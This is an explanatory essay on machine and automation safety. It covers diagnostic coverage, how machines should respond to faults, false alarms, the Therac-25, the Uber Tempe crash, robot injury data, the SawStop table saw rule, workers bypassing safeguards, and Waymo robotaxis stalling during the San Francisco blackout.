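Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that these checks can detect. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you*, gives the formula from the current edition of the standard:

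DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_DD is the rate of detectable dangerous failures and λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures. IFA lists four classes: none (below 60%), low (from 60%), medium (from 90%) and high (from 99%).

For a whole system, the designer averages the coverage of the parts, giving more weight to those that fail more often. The table does this for the earlier channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years, using invented coverage figures:

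| Part | Dangerous failures per year | Coverage | Detectable failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.0100 | 99% | 0.0099 |
| Control unit | 0.0100 | 90% | 0.0090 |
| Drive | 0.0133 | 60% | 0.0080 |
| **Whole channel** | **0.0333** | **81%** | **0.0269** |

About once in 155 years, the channel will still have a dangerous failure that no test detects. Better tests on the drive would help most, since it fails most often and has the weakest coverage. Raising the drive's coverage to 90% would bring the average coverage to 93%.

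Average coverage can also mislead, as IFA points out. Fitting a scanner that fails a tenth as often makes the channel more reliable but lowers its average coverage from 81% to 74%, because the scanner is the best-tested part and now contributes a smaller share of the failures.

### Stopping, running on or logging

Machine builders have traditionally designed machines to stop as soon as they detect a fault in a safety function. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, argues that this is unnecessarily strict when a second channel still works, and that unwanted stops give people a reason to bypass safeguards.

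A warning alone is defensible only if it leaves someone enough time to act. If both scanner outputs have failed, the arm has to stop, because a worker could walk in at any moment, before anyone can act on a warning.

If only one output has failed, the danger is that the other will fail too. With channels that each fail dangerously about once in 30 years, the chance that the second fails within a week of the first is about 1 in 1,600. A first failure occurs about every 15 years, so a cell that always kept running for a week after a first failure would lose both channels about once in 23,000 years. Although that is rare, the cell has only one channel during that week, which corresponds to performance level (PL) b.

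The calculation also leaves out common-cause failures, such as coolant seeping into both connectors. ZVEI therefore allows continued operation only after a random failure of a single component, and warns designers not to extend the period based solely on the calculation for random failures.

| Fault in the cell | When could it hurt someone? | Defensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanner outputs have failed | When the next worker walks in | Stop at once |
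| One output has failed, from a known random cause | When the second output fails | Finish the casting and stop, or run on briefly with a warning |
| A brake holds 180% of the load it needs to, down from 190% a year ago | In about eight years, at the same rate of wear | Log it for maintenance |

ZVEI puts the limit for operating with a weakened safety function at up to a week for systems available at the time. The machine must stop when this period ends or a second fault appears, and nobody may reset the period without a repair. The logic that determines whether a fault is tolerable has to be at least as reliable as the safety function itself.

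The white paper also describes two ways to keep a machine running indefinitely. One is to activate another safety function, such as a limit that keeps the arm very slow. This is reasonable if the slower arm poses less risk. The other relies on extra measures by the operator, and ZVEI's examples include warning tape and trained staff. Tape is a poor substitute for a scanner, for the same reason that ISO 12100 ranks warnings last. ZVEI, which represents companies that sell automation equipment, acknowledged in 2019 that no standard yet described this kind of operation.

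### What a useful message contains

A fault message should state what has failed, what the machine will do and what the reader should do. In the cell it might read: "Scanner output 2 has failed. The arm will stop after this casting. Stay out and call maintenance." The worker at the opening mainly needs the last sentence. The technician needs the first, plus the wire number and the time of the fault, so one fault may need two messages in two places.

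ZVEI recommends a yellow light for a machine running with a fault, because international rules reserve yellow for abnormal conditions. A flashing light attracts more attention, and a triangular one helps people who cannot distinguish the colours. When the machine depends on extra measures by the operator, she must also acknowledge the message within a set time. If she does not, the machine goes to another safe state, just as a broken wire applies the brakes on a train.

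The designer has to settle much of this before anyone builds the machine. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)* explains that the standard now requires a detailed specification of each safety function. Certifico reproduces the list of the specification's contents, which includes the permitted response time and, where necessary, how the machine can return to a safe state after a detected fault.

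### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

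On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, and quickly corrected the mistake. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she started the treatment, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on the machine described Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low.

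The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which looked like an underdose, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had just felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later, and later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180.

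*The Operator Interface*, a companion text to the article, explains why pressing "P" seemed normal. Serious errors caused a "suspend", which required a full reset. After a "pause", the operator could resume with that one key up to five times. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had also led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

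The low reading was probably misleading because the chambers that measured the dose had saturated, meaning the radiation exceeded their range. According to a US Food and Drug Administration memorandum, the software did not alert the operator when this happened. A plausibility check could have treated a saturated chamber as a reason to suspend treatment, since it is safer to assume an overdose when a machine cannot distinguish one from an underdose.

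A clearer message might have prevented the second exposure, but not the first, which was over before the message appeared. Three weeks later, the same fault harmed another patient in Tyler, who died even though the operator rushed into the room instead of pressing "P". The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but independent protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

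Reports also failed to reach other hospitals. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, AECL wrote to the hospital that no machine malfunction could have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The physicist in Tyler said AECL told him much the same after the first accident there, although Leveson and Turner point out that the company must have known of at least one earlier case. The hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April, and the second patient received his overdose four days later. Reports of a fault that could injure people at other sites need to reach the manufacturer, the regulator and the other users as well as the operator.

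### Why most alarms can be false

Diagnostic coverage does not count false alarms, so a test that reported a fault every time would have 100% coverage but be useless. Even a test that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare.

Suppose a test detects 99% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks on healthy equipment, and that one check in 10,000 involves a real fault. In a million checks:

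| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **10,098** | **989,902** | **1,000,000** |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. If the test runs once a minute, workers will hear about five false alarms in an eight-hour shift, while a real fault will occur about once every 21 shifts. They would soon conclude that the alarm means nothing.

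Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent. If the machine raises an alarm only after two positive results in a row, about half of its alarms are real, and requiring three raises that to about 99%. But errors often have a lasting cause, such as a reflection from a shiny casting, which will give the same sensor another false reading a moment later. Repetition also takes time, which may not matter for a slowly wearing brake but does when a person is in the arm's path.

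### What false alarms do to people

In an experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm caught only 8 failures but never sounded in a normal trial. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

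| Alarm | Average response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The detection score measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, and higher is better. The students responded more slowly and scored lower on detection with the alarm that gave many false alarms than with no alarm. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, so they were not simply ignoring it, and their slow responses suggest that they checked the gauge first.

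False alarms also made the students worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, compared with students who had a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues had expected this because earlier results suggested that false alarms make people monitor the equipment themselves. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had used eye tracking to study where people looked under similar conditions.

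The experiment used small groups of students with little at stake, and failures were far more common than in a factory. It could overstate or understate what happens with real machines. In the third group, 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were real, compared with 1% in the worked example. The students could also check the gauge, whereas a worker cannot see whether a relay has welded and the Therac-25 operator could not see her patient.

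### One second in Tempe

Uber tried to limit false alarms in its self-driving test cars by delaying the response. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
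| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and finally bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision, and a one-second delay begins without an alert |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

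Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The software delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

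The design therefore relied on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber for inadequate supervision and noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

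An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late as well. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. To stop short of the woman, someone would have had to brake fully about two seconds before the impact.

Automatic braking could have done more in the time available. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began, and braking at a constant 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so with only the delay removed, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

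The Volvo's own collision system might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car would have avoided her in 17 cases and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

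The automated system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, so self-tests would not have helped. But the software had detected an object in the road and kept changing its classification. An alert for every such object might have sounded so often that operators stopped listening, but the car could have eased off the accelerator. A gentle response does little harm when the alarm is false, so it can start on weaker evidence than hard braking.

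The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Uber later phased out the delay, let the software brake hard to reduce an impact, and changed its radar frequency so Volvo's system could stay on.

### Lights and sounds that announce a movement

Even when nothing is wrong, a machine can signal what it is about to do. A reversing lorry beeps, and a mobile robot can project its path onto the floor or flash an indicator before it turns. In the cell, a lamp on the arm could light up a second before the arm swings towards the opening.

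People have to know what a light signal means, and the conventions can conflict. ZVEI suggests flashing to show that a change is imminent and yellow to show an abnormal condition. On a car, a flashing yellow light means the driver intends to turn. A visitor who sees one on a mobile robot could reasonably take it for a fault, a turn or a general warning to keep away.

People may not understand a signal light even if a standard defines its meaning. To test whether they do, researchers would have to show the signal to people who have never seen the robot, ask them where it will move next, and measure whether they get out of the way sooner than people who see no signal. The alarm experiment doesn't show whether people understand a signal without being told its meaning, because its participants knew in advance what the alarm meant.

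How often the warning sounds also matters. If the arm makes two swings a minute and beeps before each, the worker hears 960 beeps in an eight-hour shift, although she enters the cell only six times. Sounding the beep only when the scanner detects someone in the warning field would make it much rarer and more relevant. But the beep would then depend on the scanner, so a worker who had learned to treat silence as safe would get no warning if the scanner missed her.

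## Do protective stops prevent injuries, and why are they disabled?

A designer can calculate how often a protective stop will fail, but not how many injuries it will prevent. The evidence on injuries comes mainly from death records, accident reports and insurance claims. These sources show fairly well what people were doing when a robot hurt them, but seldom show whether the safeguards were missing, bypassed or broken.

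### Who gets hurt, and doing what

In 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts in an American car plant struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker there. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes this as the country's first robot-related death. The arm kept working, and nobody found Williams for 30 minutes.

The first official researchers seem to have missed his death. When another worker died in a die-casting cell in 1984, CDC (1985), the US public health agency, called it the first documented case in the country. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, called it the first publicly documented one. The worker had entered the cell without shutting off the power. The CDC investigators thought the safeguard around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate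 than accidental entry. They also found that nobody at the plant seemed to have recognised that the back of the robot could crush a person against a fixed pole as it moved.

Layne searched descriptions of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot" and "driverless", and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the victim came into contact with a robot moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The record gave the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

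The total depends heavily on the search method. ISHN's *OSHA in the Age of Robotics* cites an earlier count in which NIOSH, Layne's own institute, found 61 deaths in a period two years shorter. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and Layne suspects that 41 is too low.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines injuries that people survived, using reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. In 54 of them the robot was a stationary one. Those accidents left 66 injuries, and the most common were severed fingers and broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke people's legs and feet. Finger amputations are so prominent partly because employers have to report amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA, but not bruises.

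*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019. In just over half, the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and in another 36% it collided with the worker. Many of the accidents during operation involved unusual jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

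*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest collection, with 1,076 insurance claims. About 85% of them involved no more than a week off work.

| Study | Cases | Task or phase | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths | Maintenance in at least 24 | Description mentions a cell, cage or curtain in 10 |
| Lee and colleagues | 369 accidents | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% | Not part of these totals |
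| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims | Robot had power in 522, had none in 202, unknown in 352 | Caged robot in 150, uncaged in 336, unknown in 590 |

These figures do not show how often a safeguard was absent, bypassed or defective. Even when a claim involves a caged robot, the worker may have opened the cage, its interlock may have failed, or she may have sprained her back beside it.

Layne summarises four individual investigations, including that of the 1984 death. In another, a robotic platform struck a worker who had unintentionally tripped a light sensor. In the third, a moulding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In the fourth, a driverless forklift reactivated while someone was removing debris from it. In all four, nobody had properly shut down the robot and locked off its power. A protective stop cannot replace these steps during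 maintenance, because an arm stopped by a scanner may still be able to restart.

The Ohio claims also include many injuries that no protective stop could have prevented. Strains and falls made up 31% of the claims and 57% of the $8.3 million cost, although a few very expensive claims dominate the cost figures. Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but their category includes ordinary tasks such as welding and material handling, so the figure does not mean that light, force-limited arms caused three-quarters of the injuries.

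### Why the counts do not give a rate

An injury rate requires a measure of exposure as well as a count of injuries. Suppose workers at one factory enter robot cells 10,000 times a year and two get hurt, while workers at another enter 100,000 times and four get hurt. The second factory has twice as many injuries but one-fifth the injury rate per entry.

Layne found nine deaths in 1998–2002, nine in 2003–2007, seven in 2008–2012 and nine in 2013–2017. Between 1993 and 2017, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the number of robots in American workplaces also grew several times over, deaths per robot must have fallen. But nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the robots, so any fall could reflect better stops, better fences or fewer people in the cells.

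In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new robot safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Claims would also fall if factories employed fewer people, or if more employers insured themselves, as most very large employers already do, because the state fund does not cover self-insured employers.

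Prevented accidents are even harder to count, because accident records include cases where a protective stop failed to prevent an injury but not cases where it succeeded. A worker who enters the robot cell six times a shift, 250 shifts a year, triggers 1,500 stops. Some of these may have saved her from injury, but the log records the same event whether the arm would have hit her or she would have waited for it to pass.

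Researchers can get around this by comparing workplaces. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American establishments from 2005 to 2011. An additional 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. This suggests that robots can make a workplace safer overall, for instance by taking over dangerous jobs, but it does not isolate the effect of the stops. A study of that effect would have to compare similar cells with different safeguards, and it would need a very large number of cells because robot injuries are so rare.

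### Saws that stop on contact with skin

Table saws injure far more people than robots do, and one kind has a stop that works similarly to a protective stop. SawStop, an American company, invented this stop in 1999. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* explains that skin conducts electricity better than dry wood does. When the saw detects the difference, it triggers a brake. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the brake stops the blade and the mechanism pulls it below the table.

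Unlike a scanner, this device reacts only after contact, so it has to be extremely fast. In 2017 the Commission proposed a test in which a probe standing in for a finger approaches the blade at 1 metre per second, and the saw may cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The probe covers that distance in 3.5 milliseconds. A system that took a tenth of a second to react, like the scanner in the robot cell, would let the probe travel 10 centimetres.

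The Commission estimated that its rule would prevent or reduce the severity of more than 49,000 treated injuries a year. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports the National Consumers League's figure of 54,850 blade-contact injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations. If both figures are right, the rule would have prevented or made less severe about nine in ten of these injuries. But it covered only new saws, so it could not have had this effect until people had replaced nearly all their old ones. The estimate is also a projection, not a measured fall in injuries among owners of such saws.

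Ordinary blade guards have a less encouraging record. ENR cites a Commission analysis that found no reduction in table saw injuries from 2010 to 2018, despite a voluntary standard requiring modular guards. The guards may still have prevented some injuries, because many older saws remained in use and people may have bought or used more saws. But the Commission provisionally concluded that the standard did not adequately address blade contact.

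Critics mainly disputed the cost of the rule and its effect on competition:

- **Price.** Manufacturers argued that the rule would make saws more expensive, as LAist reports.
- **Small firms.** SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the Commission's analysis of the impact on small businesses deficient.
- **Patents.** Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, an industry document, points out that SawStop sued the saw maker Felder in May 2024, although the Commission had cited Felder's technology as an alternative to SawStop's.

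The patent objection is serious. People associated with SawStop had petitioned for the rule in 2003, and a safety requirement that only one company can easily meet gives that company considerable power over its competitors. But the objection concerns who may sell the device, not how many fingers it would save. *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a CPSC commissioner's statement, put the rule's possible net benefit at $2.32 billion a year.

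The Commission began work on the rule in 2011, proposed it in 2017 and published a supplemental proposal in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would drop the rule, along with others that it said no longer matched its priorities. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* quotes the Commission's chairman objecting to rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition. The withdrawal, published in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 29 September 2025. To regulate the hazard in future, the Commission will have to publish a new proposal.

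### How often do people defeat safeguards?

A stop cannot protect anyone once a worker has disabled it, for example by bridging a switch with a wire, taping down a sensor, or removing a guard and leaving it off. German accident insurers had long suspected from their investigations that this was common, but no reliable estimates existed (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006). The insurers therefore studied metalworking firms in 2004 and 2005. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that people had defeated around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. The practice was also widespread on newer machines, so outdated equipment was not the only cause.

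That survey is now two decades old. The insurers' research institute, IFA, ran a newer one between late 2019 and summer 2022, questioning 840 company safety specialists. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), the survey found that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, that management mostly tolerates this, and that the tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

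The fall from 37% to "more than a quarter" does not establish that tampering has declined, because the first figure is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines across companies. If each machine has four devices and people defeat 10% of them at random, about 34% of machines will have at least one defeated device. Tampering could therefore have fallen by more than the two figures suggest, or the difference could just be between industries. IFA describes the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation of the subject.

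Even occasional bypassing can add more risk than the failures that engineers calculate. In the earlier example of a two-channel stop with yearly tests and a 2% common-cause share, both channels would be out of action together for about six hours a year, averaged over many such cells. If a worker bypasses the scanner for one eight-hour shift a year, the cell is unprotected for longer than that. Those hours are also more dangerous than average, because the worker probably bypassed the scanner to go in while the arm was moving.

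### What makes a bypass worthwhile

People most often disable protective stops to get their work done. KANBrief attributes many bypasses to machines that offer no safe way to set up, adjust or troubleshoot them. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, adds cleaning to these tasks and explains that operators see a protective device as harassment when it does not suit how the machine has to work.

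In the robot cell, the incentive could take several forms:

- **Lost time.** Clearing a jammed casting takes 20 seconds, but stopping the arm, leaving the cell, pressing reset and restarting adds two minutes. With ten jams a shift, the worker loses 20 minutes.
- **Poor visibility.** The gripper keeps dropping castings just inside the machine tool, where nobody can see it from outside the fence.
- **No setup mode.** A technician has to watch the gripper close on a casting from half a metre away, but the arm moves only when the cell is empty.
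- **Needless stops.** The scanner halts the arm whenever somebody walks past, or it reacts to reflections from the castings.

Each problem has a different remedy. A better pallet could prevent most of the jams, and a camera or a window would let the worker see the gripper from outside. A smaller protective field reduces needless stops, but it must still satisfy the distance formula.

The technician needs a setup mode that lets the arm move slowly while she is inside. Robots usually provide one through a handheld control with a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while she holds the switch in the middle position, and no faster than 250 millimetres per second. If she lets go or clenches her hand in alarm, the arm stops. The switch works on the same principle as the driver's pedal on the Waterfall train, but it is harder to hold down by accident because she has to grip it.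 She could still tape it in the middle position if the mode were too slow or awkward to use.

### Making a bypass difficult

ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for guards, asks designers to look for incentives first and remove or reduce them. It then sets out measures against defeating an interlock by hand or with readily available objects, such as tape, wire or a spare key. If the robot cell had a gate with a switch, they would work roughly like this:

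| Measure | At the gate | How someone could still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | The switch sits behind a cover, out of reach when the gate is open | Remove the cover with tools |
| Coded actuator | The switch responds only to a coded tag on the gate, so an ordinary magnet has no effect | Use a second tag that carries an accepted code |
| Permanent fixing | Rivets or one-way screws hold the tag in place | Drill them out |
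| Monitoring by the control system | The arm stops if the gate has apparently stayed closed through several pallet changes | Use the bypass only between pallet changes |

A coded actuator is harder to bypass when more codes are possible. If every actuator of the same model works, a technician can use a spare to bypass the interlock. ISO 14119 classes coding as high only when more than 1,000 codes are possible.

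The scanner's test pulses also help against tampering, because they expose a deliberate bridge to the 24-volt supply just as they expose a crushed cable. But neither test pulses nor coded tags stop a worker from climbing the fence. If the gate becomes harder to bypass and the jams continue, she may choose a more dangerous route than the one the designer closed off.

### Is a bypass the designer's fault?

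Hofmann's article attributes most tampering to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept. On this view, a guard that people have to bypass to do their work is a design fault. For example, clearing jams is part of the normal use of a machine that handles castings. A designer who provides no safe way to do it has failed to design for a foreseeable task, and adding a warning sign does not correct that.

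Lee and colleagues put more weight on the operator. They classify the direct cause of 237 of the 369 Korean accidents as unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous place. They also examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers and found that none considered the operators' personal characteristics, which they want future assessments to include.

"Entering a dangerous place" describes what a worker did without showing whether she had a safer way to do the job. If she reached into a moving cell because it had no setup mode, she would count as behaving unsafely even though the designer could have removed her reason for reaching in. Some workers do take risks that a better machine would not prevent, but an assessment that listed every task inside the cell, and how someone could do each one with the safeguards working, would probably prevent more accidents than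 one that tried to identify careless people.

The employer shares responsibility. A designer cannot foresee that the factory will switch to cheaper castings that jam three times as often, or that a supervisor will praise whoever restarts the line fastest. The German finding that managers mostly tolerate tampering is evidence against blaming only the designer or the worker. According to DGUV, machine manufacturers and operators in Germany now both have a duty to prevent tampering and incentives for it.

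The case for blaming the design is strongest when many people defeat the same device for the same task, and weakest when one person ignores a quick, workable setup mode to save a few seconds. A factory can find out which situation it has by recording who needed to enter, for what task, and how long the approved method took. If technicians on every shift keep a spare tag to bypass the same gate, switching to a better-coded tag will not make the jams easier to clear.

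## When is stopping the wrong response?

A stop is safe only if the machine endangers nobody where it stops, for as long as it stays there. When the scanner stops the arm in the robot cell, the factory loses a few minutes of production, but nothing is about to run into the arm and nobody outside the cell needs the space it takes up. But a car that stops in the middle lane of a fast road may be hit by traffic from behind, and a two-legged robot that loses power beside a worker may fall on her.

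### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it seeks a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a suitable place. This state may still be dangerous, because it is only the least dangerous one the vehicle can reach.

| Response | What still has to work | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The brakes | Passengers, people in vehicles behind, anyone who needs the road |
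| Pull over | Brakes, steering, and sensors that can find a free space | Cyclists and pedestrians at the roadside, anyone beside or under the car |
| Drive on slowly to a better place | Almost everything | Anyone the car fails to detect |

Responses that leave the car in a better place also require it to do more after something has failed. For a faulty car to pull over, its steering, braking and sensing must be fail-operational, at least until the manoeuvre is complete.

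A robotaxi that keeps moving slowly instead of stopping can give the driver behind it much more room to avoid a crash. Suppose she is travelling at 80 km/h behind a van, which swerves away to reveal a stationary robotaxi 50 metres ahead. If she reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, she needs about 69 metres to stop, so she hits the robotaxi at about 58 km/h. If the robotaxi were still moving at 30 km/h, she would only have to slow to its speed, and a gap of 35 metres would be enough.

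Pulling over can also cause less dramatic problems. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a robotaxi that pulled out of the traffic lane into an area behind cones. Other cars followed it into the closed road, and six robotaxis got stuck. The first could not reroute because its only other path led onto the freeway, where the company did not yet let its cars drive without a human at the wheel.

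### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross and waits for an answer.

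Two filings to California's Public Utilities Commission cover the evening, one from the company, Waymo (2026), and one from the city, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic signals begin to fail, and the cars cope |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
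| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo stops on the way |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about another Waymo, which is keeping a fire crew from a working fire |
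| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff ask again when help will reach the ambulance |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of stranded cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

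Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 23:00, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest by hand, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. SFCTA's summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops, about two per car. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 as cars stuck in intersections, whereas Waymo says its retrievals include cars parked out of the way.

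These counts do not measure how badly the cars blocked the streets. A two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once, and Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks many more incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy, but it says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

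Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for it to address in that proceeding. The delayed ambulance makes this hard to accept, even if most of the stops did little harm.

### Seventy people for a whole fleet

A single car can reasonably wait a minute at a dark junction for confirmation, but problems arose when hundreds of cars requested it from the same small group of people.

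CBS News reports that about 70 remote assistants are on hand at a time for Waymo's whole fleet. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they are based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 36 cars.

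An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 70 assistants look after 800 cars and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 70 a minute. On a normal day each car asks once in 20 minutes of driving, which makes at most 40 requests a minute, and no car waits long. In a blackout, each car asks after every five minutes of driving. At that rate 350 moving cars keep all 70 assistants busy, so the other 450 stand still, each for about six and a half minutes at a time. Doubling the number of assistants would clear the queue, as would giving the cars a way to cross without asking.

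Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals surge, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to the company's director of product management, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should work well for the next blackout, but an earthquake would raise different questions. In Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, says regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle one, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says they should require backup remote staff.

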